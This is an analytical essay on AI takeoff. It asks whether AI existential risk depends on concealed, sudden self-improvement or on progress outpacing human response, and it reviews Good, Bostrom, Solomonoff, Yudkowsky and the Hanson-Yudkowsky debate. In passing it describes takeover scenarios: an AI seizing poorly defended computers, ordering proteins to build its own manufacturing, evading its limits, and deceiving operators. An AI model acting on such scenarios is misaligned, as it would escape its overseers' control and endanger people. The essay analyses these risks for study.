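# Does the Case for AI Risk Depend on Hidden, Sudden Self-Improvement, or Only on Progress Faster Than People Can Respond?

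## Two readings of the argument and the terms for comparing them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people will wipe out humanity or take permanent control of its future. The mathematician I. J. Good published a version of the idea's central mechanism in 1965. Much of the later writing tied the danger to one scenario, in which a program of modest ability (a *seed AI*) rewrites its own code, gets better at rewriting it, and surpasses every human ability within hours or weeks, before anyone notices.

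Companies now train each new AI model in a long, expensive run that many people know about, and they use existing models to help make the next one. That still counts as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing the work that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from cases where people do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. But a training run that fills a data centre looks little like a program changing itself unobserved, so a sceptic can fairly ask whether the case for worry still holds.

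### The argument in four steps

Without the picture, the argument runs like this:

1. People build very capable AI systems.
2. The aims of those systems differ from ours.
3. People fail to correct this in time.
4. People lose control for good.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) covers similar ground in six premises, but four steps are enough to show where timing matters. Only step 3 has a deadline. Step 1 could take two years or two hundred. Step 2 concerns what ends up inside a system, however long it took to get there. The "for good" in step 4 refers to how long the loss lasts, not how quickly it happens.

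Carlsmith argues that there is a deadline because some mistakes grow. A collapsed bridge does limited damage, but an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory becomes harder to contain as it spreads. A capable system that seeks power, and can perhaps copy itself, resembles the virus. This leaves much less room for trial and error than people had with aircraft, which they made safe partly by learning from many crashes. The deadline is the point of no return, when people can no longer prevent the outcome, even if the harm itself comes later.

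Write *s* for the date of the first detectable sign of danger, *n* for the point of no return, and *R* for the response time, which covers noticing the sign, deciding what to do and doing it. People correct the problem in time only if

*R* < *n* − *s*

The right-hand side is the window for correction. It can be too short in two different ways, and each gives one reading of the argument.

On the *surprise reading*, improvement is hidden and sudden, and the first sign comes so late that *s* and *n* nearly coincide. On the *pace reading*, improvement is visible and the first sign comes early. Newspapers report it and committees meet, but *n* arrives before the committees finish.

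Suppose published tests show in March that a company's models deceive their operators, the point of no return falls in December, and an effective remedy takes two years to agree on and build. Nobody hid anything, but the window is nine months, so the remedy is fifteen months late. Now suppose the remedy takes only a week, but the first sign appears one day before the point of no return. The remedy is six days late. An earlier warning would have prevented the failure in this second case, while only a quicker response or slower progress could have prevented it in the first.

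The surprise reading is associated with the older picture of a program rewriting itself, but the pace reading also has advocates. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* comes close to stating the pace reading alone. It argues that the world will have to handle a run of challenges on "a timescale far shorter than what human institutions are designed for", without time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. These challenges go well beyond misaligned AI and include how to share power afterwards.

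The pace reading also appears in spoken debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The corpus now runs to March 2026. Among the pessimistic arguments on existential risk, fourteen chains rest on a misaligned superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans, which is step 2 of the argument. Eleven rest on technology outpacing human oversight, which is close to the pace reading of step 3. One podcast's guests are not a representative sample of expert opinion, and how often they made an argument does not show whether it is right.

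The study's comparison of two guests, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, is more useful. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. The first disagreement is about how *R* compares with *n* − *s*, and the second is about whether *n* exists. Koçak and colleagues do not list concealment among the pair's root disagreements.

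### What it means to depend on a premise

A premise is *necessary* for a conclusion if the conclusion cannot hold without it. It is *sufficient* if it guarantees the conclusion by itself. A burst pipe is sufficient to ruin a carpet, but it isn't necessary, because a slow leak that nobody repairs will ruin the carpet too. Proving that no pipe has burst therefore does little to show that the carpet is safe.

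Given steps 1 and 2, hidden and sudden improvement is almost sufficient for step 3, because people cannot correct what they have no time to see. Safeguards already in place might still hold, however. Hidden and sudden improvement is necessary for step 3 only if people can always respond in time to progress they can see. Someone who shows that today's training runs are neither hidden nor sudden has ruled out one route to step 3, but still has to show that visible progress will not be too fast for people to respond.

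A premise can also be necessary to one author's argument without being necessary to the conclusion. If a writer argues that people will lose control of AI because takeoff will last a week, and it actually takes ten years, that argument fails. Other arguments for the same conclusion may be unaffected.

A premise can account for most of the estimated risk even if the argument doesn't require it. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 12 percent, with 10 points from surprise and 2 from pace. If they reject the surprise route, their estimate should fall sharply, perhaps to 2 percent, unless they now expect fast, visible progress in the futures where they used to expect a hidden jump. So the case for AI risk may not logically require surprise, even if how worried to be depends largely on it.

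### Speed, discontinuity, locality and visibility

The surprise reading combines several properties of a takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. *Speed* is how much capability rises in a given time. *Discontinuity* is a jump well off the earlier trend. *Locality* is whether one project pulls away from the rest of the world or the whole economy advances together. *Visibility* is how much of what is happening people can see, and which people can see it.

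Speed and discontinuity are the easiest terms to separate, because progress can have either property without the other. If some measure of capability doubles every month, it reaches 4,096 times its starting value after a year. That is extremely fast, but anyone who plotted the first three months on a logarithmic scale could have predicted the remaining nine by extending the line. The reverse case is a field that barely moves for decades, makes one leap, and then barely moves again. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* draws the same distinction, describing continuity as a measure of surprise, and gives nuclear weapons as an example of a historical jump in explosive power. It also warns that people often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably.

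The chapter's list includes speed, continuity, polarity (close to what locality means here) and homogeneity, which is how alike the various AI systems are. It omits visibility, which other authors treat as part of speed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) divide the takeoff question into how quickly capabilities will improve after reaching human level and whether the improvement will be "observable in time to respond".

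The two halves need separate answers, for a reason given in the RAND report. Capability can rise quickly inside laboratories while spreading slowly through the economy, which leaves outsiders little to observe until a company deploys something. This also makes it harder to compare authors who define takeoff speed differently. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Others measure the time between two levels of machine ability. Sarma and colleagues point out that these definitions can give different results if the rapid gains come before deployment.

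Visibility is usually partial, as in late 2026. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic announced in May that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. So the public knows that AI is helping to improve AI. But Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, because it said the evidence might help competitors. Salvaggio doubts that this feedback loop will lead to runaway improvement, because the gains are concentrated in tasks whose answers a machine can check.

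Locality was a main point of disagreement between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. It tends to accompany the surprise reading, since a jump in one laboratory is easier to miss than a jump across an economy. The pace reading requires progress to be fast relative to *R*, but not local, discontinuous or concealed.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Nearly everyone quotes a passage from Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", published in 1965. Good finished the first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, according to the author's note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, Good argues, the machine "could design even better machines". Good concludes that an "intelligence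 explosion" would unquestionably follow and human intelligence would be "left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good doesn't say how long the intelligence explosion would take. The metaphor suggests speed, but people also speak of population explosions that last for decades. The only date in his discussion is for the building of the machine, which he thought more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, and even a correct one would not have implied that the explosion would take only hours or weeks.

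The passage doesn't involve secrecy either. If anything, the remark about docility assumes the opposite, since a machine can only tell people how to control it if they know about it and are talking to it. Good's machine designs other machines rather than editing itself, which is closer to a company using one model to build its successor than to a seed AI. Ord observes that Good only implies the chain in which each system designs the next.

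Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so it wasn't chiefly a warning. Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity*, credited Good with "the essence of the runaway" but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good supplies a mechanism for step 1 and briefly touches on step 2 in the proviso about docility, but doesn't address step 3. Later authors added the timescale and the concealment.

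### Bostrom's three speeds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave figures for how long a takeoff might last. He defines takeoff as the period from when a machine matches an ordinary adult equipped with the information and tools of the day to when it vastly exceeds humanity's combined intellectual power. He sorts the possible durations into three classes and describes what people could do in each.

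| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try one approach after another, train experts, campaign, negotiate treaties, build new infrastructure | Everyone, in time |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply systems that already exist, with little time for analysis, testing or hard problems of coordination | Possibly only a small group of insiders |
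| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on earlier preparations; at the slow end, take some simple action planned in advance | Possibly nobody until too late |

The durations are in clock time, but the third column shows why the boundaries between the classes fall roughly where they do. An eighteen-month takeoff counts as moderate because treaties and surveillance systems take longer than eighteen months to set up. A civilisation that could negotiate and enforce a treaty in four weeks would have, in the same eighteen months, most of the opportunities to respond that Bostrom attributes only to a slow takeoff. Anyone who uses these classes therefore also adopts the estimate of *R* built into them.

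Preparation is more valuable in a faster takeoff because people have only their early plans to rely on. In a slow takeoff, most of those plans become obsolete as better ones appear.

In Bostrom's account, visibility also depends on speed. A fast takeoff needs no concealment because it is over before news of it can spread. Bostrom discusses deliberate concealment in moderate takeoffs, where a government or a small private team might keep its project secret, and in a separate account of how a machine might seize power. An event can therefore escape correction because someone hides it, or because an hour is too short for anyone to understand what is happening.

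Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable and expected a fast or moderate one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, sets out the reasoning as a series of premises leading to the conclusion that human-level AI will probably become superintelligent "within minutes to years". The guide expresses doubt about this argument, but even if the argument is sound, it doesn't settle which reading is right. If the change takes minutes, there will be nothing to see until it is over. If it takes years, people may well see what is happening and have "some chance to respond", in Bostrom's phrase, through existing institutions.

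## How fast a self-rewriting program was expected to improve

The minutes and hours in Bostrom's fast class go back to an older idea of how a machine would improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked that idea out in detail in the 2000s, at a small research organisation then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His seed AI has access to its own source code, the text of instructions that programmers write. It improves in a loop:

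1. The program reads part of its code and works out what that part is for.
2. It writes a replacement that should do the job better.
3. It runs the new version and compares the results with the old ones.
4. If the new version is better, the program keeps it and starts again, now slightly better at steps 1 to 3.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes four stages in a program's understanding of its own code. At the first, the program can only tidy the code so that the same method runs faster. At the second, it can recognise that two differently written pieces of code serve the same purpose, which Yudkowsky thought no program in 2002 could do unaided. At the third, it can invent new methods and test them against a simple internal measure, such as how quickly it recalls a concept. At the fourth, it can connect an understanding of what intelligence is to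 particular lines of code, and so invent parts that make the whole system more intelligent.

Human programmers would do nearly all the useful work in the early stages. Yudkowsky warned that self-improvement was a consequence of having a seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". The very short times therefore apply only to the last stage, once the program can keep improving without its programmers.

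### Why a cycle might take minutes

A self-rewriting program would improve by editing its code and running it, which computers do quickly. It would not have to wait for anything to be manufactured or delivered. Yudkowsky noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the chips of 2002 could execute billions of sequential steps in that time. He also thought people were naturally poor programmers because they have no built-in sense for code, and he compared them to a painter who has no visual cortex and has to work pixel by pixel. A program designed with such a sense might overtake people at programming before it matched them at most other things.

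The program's rate of improvement depends heavily on the length of each cycle. Suppose, for illustration, that a cycle takes ten minutes and makes the program 1 percent more able. After a day, or 144 cycles, it is about four times as able, and after a week more than 22,000 times. If each cycle took three months, the program would improve by only about 4 percent in a year. The calculation assumes that the thousandth improvement is as easy to find as the first, and much of the later argument was about whether that is plausible.

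### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of machine learning, had modelled a similar loop in the 1980s. His version involved better computers rather than self-editing code. Ord restates it in a simple form. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. Each doubling then doubles the researchers' speed too, which halves the time to the next doubling:

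2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

After *N* doublings, 4/2^*N* years remain. When the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, six and a half weeks are left, and when they are 1,024 times as fast, about 34 hours are left. Almost all the growth falls in the last few days of a four-year process, so whether an author calls it a takeoff of years or of hours depends on whether they start counting at human level or at the tenth doubling. Yudkowsky used the same series on an early web page, which the blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity* quotes. He started from human-equivalent AI and dated the singularity to 2021.

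The figures that Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave were slower, and they depended on money. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when human researchers work alone, and every two years once an equally large community of artificial researchers has joined them. Let *c* be the size of the combined community, with the human one counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then:

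d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*, where *A* = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173

In the first equation, spending adds researchers at the current price, and in the second, the price falls faster as the number of researchers grows. Together they send *c* to infinity at a definite date. Solomonoff puts that date 4.62 years away if *R* = 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy a second community as large as the human one. With a tenth of the spending, the wait is 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it is 21.51 years, less than five times the wait at *R* = 1.

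Solomonoff preferred the eleven-year case. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and predicted only that the research community would become at least a hundred times as large within those eleven years.

The halving series works only if progress is limited by how fast researchers think. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers much faster computers would shorten the doubling time of chip performance from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen, because their work was not limited by computing power. Even if the engineers were programs, they would still have to wait for a factory to make the new chips.

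The roboticist Hans Moravec later worked out how quickly the research cycles must shrink for growth to become infinite by a finite date. If the tenth generation of machines is ten times as fast as the first, the twentieth twenty times as fast, and so on, the cycles last 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so growth never becomes infinite. If the tenth generation is a hundred times as fast as the first and the twentieth four hundred times, the cycles add up to about 3.3 years, and growth would become infinite by then. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any real cycle can keep shrinking towards zero. That would rule out infinite growth, but a process can still become extremely fast before its cycles stop shrinking.

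### From years to weeks and hours

A program that improved its own code would not have to wait for new chips to be made, so estimates of how long improvement would take were shorter. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) drew a comparison with evolution. People can try out actions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and minds running on much faster hardware might leave people behind in the same way. Vinge thought the old rules might vanish "in the blink of an eye", and asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first such machine awoke. He also mentioned the novelist Greg Bear, who pictured the major changes happening within hours.

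Vinge offered these times as analogies and did not derive them from a model of self-editing. He also did not tie them to a seed AI, because he thought computer networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology might also produce superhuman intelligence.

In 2002, Yudkowsky gave no figure for how fast a program would improve once it could go on improving by itself, writing that there was "no idea how fast progress will occur." But he argued that an AI would probably not stay near human level for long, because human intelligence is just the level evolution had reached when people began to study intelligence, and there is no reason for machines to stall at the same point.

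Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, includes the premise that, after a critical point, self-improvement reaches superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less", as quoted by Luuk (2026) in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. To make such a critical point plausible, Yudkowsky recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the first self-sustaining chain reaction. This example is a good reason to doubt experts who see no threshold ahead, but it is not evidence that an AI would reach superintelligence within weeks of crossing one.

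Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, objects that new physical technology requires experiments, and that greater intelligence does not make an experiment run faster. In his simulation, an agent that always picked the most promising idea needed 9.4 units of time to make every available discovery in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where each test took a hundred times as long. The gap largely follows from the test times he chose, so the simulation can't show how long real experiments would take. But it illustrates why a takeoff lasting weeks is easier to believe if all the important steps happen inside computers, and Luuk accepts that purely digital work avoids much of the delay.

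### The argument of "Hard Takeoff"

Yudkowsky's fullest defence of a sudden takeoff in these years was his December 2008 post "Hard Takeoff". Besides arguing from recursion, he expected jumps from insight and from sudden gains in hardware, and thought recursion would amplify them.

Yudkowsky explained recursion with a bond. If an investor spends the interest, total earnings grow in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the investor uses it to buy more bonds, they grow exponentially, d*y*/d*t* = *my*. People have long used knowledge to find more knowledge, but the brain doing the work has stayed much the same. An AI could use what it learned to improve its own brain as well. Yudkowsky thought that such a loop would either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", since smooth, gentle growth would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

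Self-improvement doesn't have to either fizzle or explode. Economists often model it as d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *A* is ability and *r* is how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. If *r* is above 1, growth runs away, and if *r* is exactly 1, it is exponential. Any value between 0 and 1 gives growth that continues without running away. As Ord notes, *r* = ½ makes ability grow with the square of time. A gentle takeoff requires a precise value of *r* only if it has to be exactly exponential.

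Runaway growth can also be slow. If ability starts at 1 and *r* = 2, the equation has it reaching infinity at time 1/*k*. That is one week if *k* is 1 per week, and ten years if *k* is 0.1 per year. The curve has the same shape in both cases, so a forecast of weeks needs some other reason to think that each round of improvement is short.

To illustrate the gains from hardware, Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it had already identified. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a large amount of computing power. He supposed that 10,000 times the hardware might make it only ten times as fast. The fifty years would then become five, which is still not a fast takeoff. But each later improvement would also run on 10,000 times as much hardware, and so would be more likely to lead to others.

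Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a small pile of uranium, most neutrons escape before they split another atom. Adding uranium gives each neutron more chances to hit one, and past a certain size the reaction sustains itself, although the physics is the same. Similarly, more hardware might carry a slowly improving AI past a critical point without any new idea. Yudkowsky added that more hardware would not do this for a program that was simply stupid.

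He used "insight" to mean the ability to do AI theory. An AI that can only adjust its own code is limited by its original design, so he expected "the real FOOM" to come when an AI could rewrite the standard textbook on artificial intelligence and find better designs. He guessed that this ability would appear at around human level, but said he did not trust the guess.

Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on any of this. He expected real development to include bottlenecks, windfalls and sudden discoveries, and recursion to magnify even small irregularities, so he believed no mathematics could predict the course quantitatively. A reader's comment under the post quotes a sentence, no longer in the post, that called six months "an unlikely high-end estimate". In the same debate, Yudkowsky accepted that two years would be fast enough for his argument.

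### A measurable question in 2013

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the matter as a question about returns, or how much further improvement an AI gets from reinvesting each improvement in itself. He introduced it with Enrico Fermi's first chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. In Fermi's reactor, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new neutrons, a number physicists call *k*. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, by which time fourteen doublings had raised it about 16,000-fold.

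The rise was so slow because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the return per cycle would have been the same, but each cycle would have been much shorter. The level would then have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

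Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and he pointed out two differences between Fermi's uranium reaction and AI. Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict when the reaction would sustain itself, but nobody understood AI designs that well. Uranium also does not push the control rod back out, whereas an AI might try to get around whatever limits it.

The report sets out three cases. If returns are low, each gain takes far more work than the last, and machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann are possible but not worth building. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, until output takes between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky thought this would leave people "some chance to react". If *k* is well above 1 and the cycles are short, one system rewrites its software or obtains much more hardware without waiting for new chip factories.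 It then orders custom proteins from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to build its own means of manufacture.

Yudkowsky still argued for the explosive case, but he now went beyond a qualitative forecast and asked each side to write down its curve of returns and state which historical observations would refute it. He also said that people probably cannot work out the date of an intelligence explosion in advance. His position on speed later loosened further. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for his book with Nate Soares, calls a rapid takeoff fairly likely but says it "doesn't matter much" to their case whether AI surpasses people quickly or slowly.

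### Whether anyone was supposed to notice

The estimates of how long improvement would take do not depend on secrecy in any of these works. If secrecy plays a part, readers have to infer it from what the AI does.

| Work | Time given | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff, 1985 | About 11 years, at his preferred level of spending | Absent |
| Vinge, 1993 | Possibly a month or two, or a day or two | Absent, but the start may surprise even the researchers |
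| Yudkowsky, 2002 | None | Absent |
| Yudkowsky's chapter, 2008 | Weeks or less after the critical point | Absent from the premise about timing |
| "Hard Takeoff", 2008 | None in the surviving text | Implied if the AI seizes computers, absent if it rents them |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | None, apart from economic doubling times in the middle case | Implied if the AI steals computing power |

Vinge expected plenty of warning. Machines would take over increasingly high-level jobs, and new ideas would spread in months rather than decades. He thought governments could understand the threat, be in "deadly fear of it", and still fail to stop progress, because whoever held back would lose an economic or military advantage to someone else. He also expected the final step to be sudden, but the failure to stop progress would begin while the threat was already visible.

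Solomonoff came even closer to the view that the risk depends on pace. He imagined relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year, and called the result "future shock". He wrote that new technologies had usually spread slowly enough for societies to adjust, but that people had still managed nuclear energy badly. His account involves no concealment, and his artificial researchers grow in number only because people keep paying for them.

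### Ability in compact, editable code

The shortest predicted times assume that a program's ability lies in its code. In Yudkowsky's 2002 design, programmers build a mind out of specialised parts and write the code for each, so improving that code makes the program more able as soon as it restarts. The design also had to be small enough for a program to read and understand. Yudkowsky observed that about 750 megabytes of DNA are enough to specify a creature that learns and reasons, which suggests that a mind's design can be compact. But an adult's skills also take some twenty years of experience, which editing a gene does not supply.

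The same picture of software underlies a safety idea in Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of the 2008 chapter. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might keep the same goals through a long series of rewrites by proving each change to its code correct before making it, much as engineers verify computer chips. He also wrote that early researchers' hope of getting intelligence by training neural networks was like alchemy.

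Today's leading models are neural networks. Their programmers write a comparatively short training program, which adjusts the billions of numbers that determine most of what a model can do. Nobody can yet read those numbers as instructions and improve them line by line. An AI that improves the training program does not become more capable itself, and any successor requires a new training run.

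## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Yudkowsky wrote "Hard Takeoff" during an argument with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who wrote for the same blog, *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, most of them from November and December 2008, and some of the comments. Each man repeatedly asked the other to clarify his claims, and several of the most useful answers are short replies in the comments. By the end, Yudkowsky had said that his argument did not require a week-long takeoff, and Hanson had forecast a world that would change far too quickly for any present-day government to keep up with.

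### One sentence with four claims

On 18 November, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not appear within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put it below 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

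Hanson's sentence combines locality (a single AI), speed (suddenly), concealment (without warning) and the size of the final lead. Anyone who doubts one of these should give the combination a low probability, so we can't tell from the 1 percent which of them Hanson rejected. Yudkowsky wrote on 1 December that most people who object to the scenario object to the "fast" part, but that Hanson had objected to the "local" part.

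### Sixty doublings in a week

In a 10 December post called "What Core Argument?", Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky the view that someone might soon design a seed AI that grows, within about a week, from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Hanson guessed that this meant growth of over twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, which would be one doubling every 2.8 hours. The two figures agree only roughly, since sixty doublings come to about 10^18.

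Hanson used "capability" to mean the total capacity to do things, something like economic output. There are nearly 10^10 people, so an AI able to overpower the world would need about 10^10 times one person's capacity, and it would presumably start far below one person. He added that the vast majority of AI researchers and growth economists would never forecast such fast growth over such a wide range.

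Yudkowsky replied in the comments that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right", unless Hanson meant the last stretch, after the AI had mastered molecular nanotechnology. He expected that pushing an AI up to a critical point would take some number of years. The AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude (about 7 to 20 doublings) before it reached nanotechnology, and by some more afterwards.

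The correction adds a long first phase in which programmers do most of the work, and nothing in Yudkowsky's reply requires them to work in secret. He also doesn't say how long the 7 to 20 doublings would take. The two men may also have been measuring different things. An AI might need a mind only a thousand times better to find a technology that multiplies its output a billionfold. Hanson's twenty orders of magnitude could then still describe the outcome but greatly overstate how much the AI has to improve itself.

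Hanson doubted that even the smaller rise would be easy. Yudkowsky argued that human thinking has many visible flaws, and that correcting them would speed up the cognitive part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that people can see a flaw without knowing how to fix it, just as he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

### Why two years would be enough

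The next day Yudkowsky published "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions without the arguments for them. He was responding to Hanson, who had just portrayed his view as a saga in which a team of geniuses builds a god. Yudkowsky thought that a takeoff, if it happened, would probably seem fast to people. But he wrote that "the core argument does not require one-week speed" and would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

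He expressed these durations as numbers of serial operations, the steps a processor performs one after another. A core running at 2 gigahertz performs two billion of them a second. Extra cores don't change the count, because they work at the same time.

| Duration | Seconds | Serial steps at 2 GHz | Yudkowsky's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 6.0 × 10^5 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Two years | 6.3 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 10^17 |
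| A century | 3.2 × 10^9 | 6.3 × 10^18 | 10^19 |

On 9 December Yudkowsky had used the same numbers to argue that a takeoff would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. He reasoned that nothing about a computer program makes the timescales that matter to people more likely. The range from the shortest physically meaningful time to the age of the universe spans about sixty powers of ten, and the stretch from a week to a century covers only four of them. An AI that needed more than a century would not matter, he argued, because a faster one would overtake it. He compared his prediction to telling someone that they won't win the lottery, which isn't bold even if the ticket holder thinks the odds are fifty-fifty.

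He called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument. It is weak because it treats each power of ten as equally likely, which makes sense only for someone who knows nothing else about the process. People do know, for example, that programmers have to build the system and find computers to run it on. Hanson said he felt like the woman in the Monty Python sketch who is cowed into giving up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is.

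Yudkowsky's forecast had not changed since 1 December, when he wrote in "Recursive Self-Improvement" that "fast" meant a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Two years lies near the middle of the range he had just called improbable. On 11 December he was answering a different question, which was how slow a takeoff could be before his conclusion failed. He thought a two-year takeoff would still be fast enough for the conclusion to hold.

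Hanson objected that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were still talking about a local takeoff, and that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

A takeoff that lasts a week, like those in Bostrom's fast class, needs no concealment. If it lasts two years, something other than speed has to keep people from stopping it. Yudkowsky's explanation was secrecy, but a slow response would explain it just as well. In Hanson's example, a government that can watch the AI from the start of the second year, but needs eighteen months to respond, is six months too late.

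The historical record on keeping secrets is mixed. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, noted that companies often keep technical secrets for months and armed forces for much longer. But he added that the Manhattan Project had trouble keeping its work from the Soviet Union, because many of the nuclear scientists supported communism.

### Why Hanson expected improvements to spread

Hanson began his case against a local takeoff with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. Tools help people make other tools, sometimes in a circle, where tool A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. UberTool believes it has found an unusually good circle. It plans to sell almost nothing at first and use its improved tools to make its own tool designers more productive. Once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it plans to "take over the world". Hanson asked what it would take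 to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

UberTool's plan doesn't require AI, so anyone who finds it absurd but expects an AI to do much the same thing has to explain how the two cases differ.

The nearest real example Hanson knew of was the work of the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco video conferencing, email, hypertext and the first mouse seen in public. Engelbart had recognised early how important computers would be, and he understood in detail how people would use them. His skilled team spent years using its own tools to build better ones, but the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s,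 and the team dispersed.

Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because he did not think Engelbart had missed a few key ideas. He thought most tools also need thousands of small insights to be useful, and that these usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. A company that shuts itself off, as UberTool plans to, loses access to most of those insights.

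In a 2010 post included in the book, Hanson made a similar argument about cities. The land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city brings people together. Anyone who could create the same arrangement on empty land would make trillions, but nobody worries that a genius will discover a theory of cities and do this first. A city works mostly because of many details, and changing one affects the others. Hanson thought that minds were the same and would also improve gradually.

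Hanson also argued that information leaks, which limits how far a leader can pull ahead. Life on Earth has left no trace of any rival form, and humans gained an enormous lead over other animals. Hanson attributed both mainly to how hard it was for innovations to pass between rivals. Early farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads because others could copy them much more easily. Britain dominated the world for a time after it began the Industrial Revolution, but it never controlled everything.

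Hanson expected the same of emulation, the technology he thought would arrive first. An emulation is software that copies a particular human brain closely enough to think as that person does. He expected investors to pour money into rival projects once news of a success got out, and he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

### Why Yudkowsky expected one system to keep its gains

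Yudkowsky accepted that Engelbart had failed, but did not think the case resembled a self-improving AI. Engelbart's team could improve its tools but not its brains. Yudkowsky commented that the most important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this explained both why human brains had taken over the world and why Engelbart had not.

On 3 December, Yudkowsky added an argument about trade between AIs. A programmer in 2008 could get a database of chess games, but not a ready-made understanding of chess to plug into a new program. Even two AIs running the same code and looking at the same apple would each form their own concept of it, and they would need a shared language before either could use what the other had learned. This would be harder still for AIs with different designs. He concluded that an AI could improve its own code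 far more easily than it could sell the improvement to an AI with a different design, so its gains would stay with it and compound.

If this is right, a takeoff can be local without being secret, because rivals might see everything the leading AI did and still be unable to use any of it.

AI's development since then partly supports each of them. Yudkowsky doubted that a machine could match people in a demanding job such as biological research unless it could also learn many other jobs, and today's leading models are general. But several companies have built models of similar ability, which fits Hanson's view that leads would be short.

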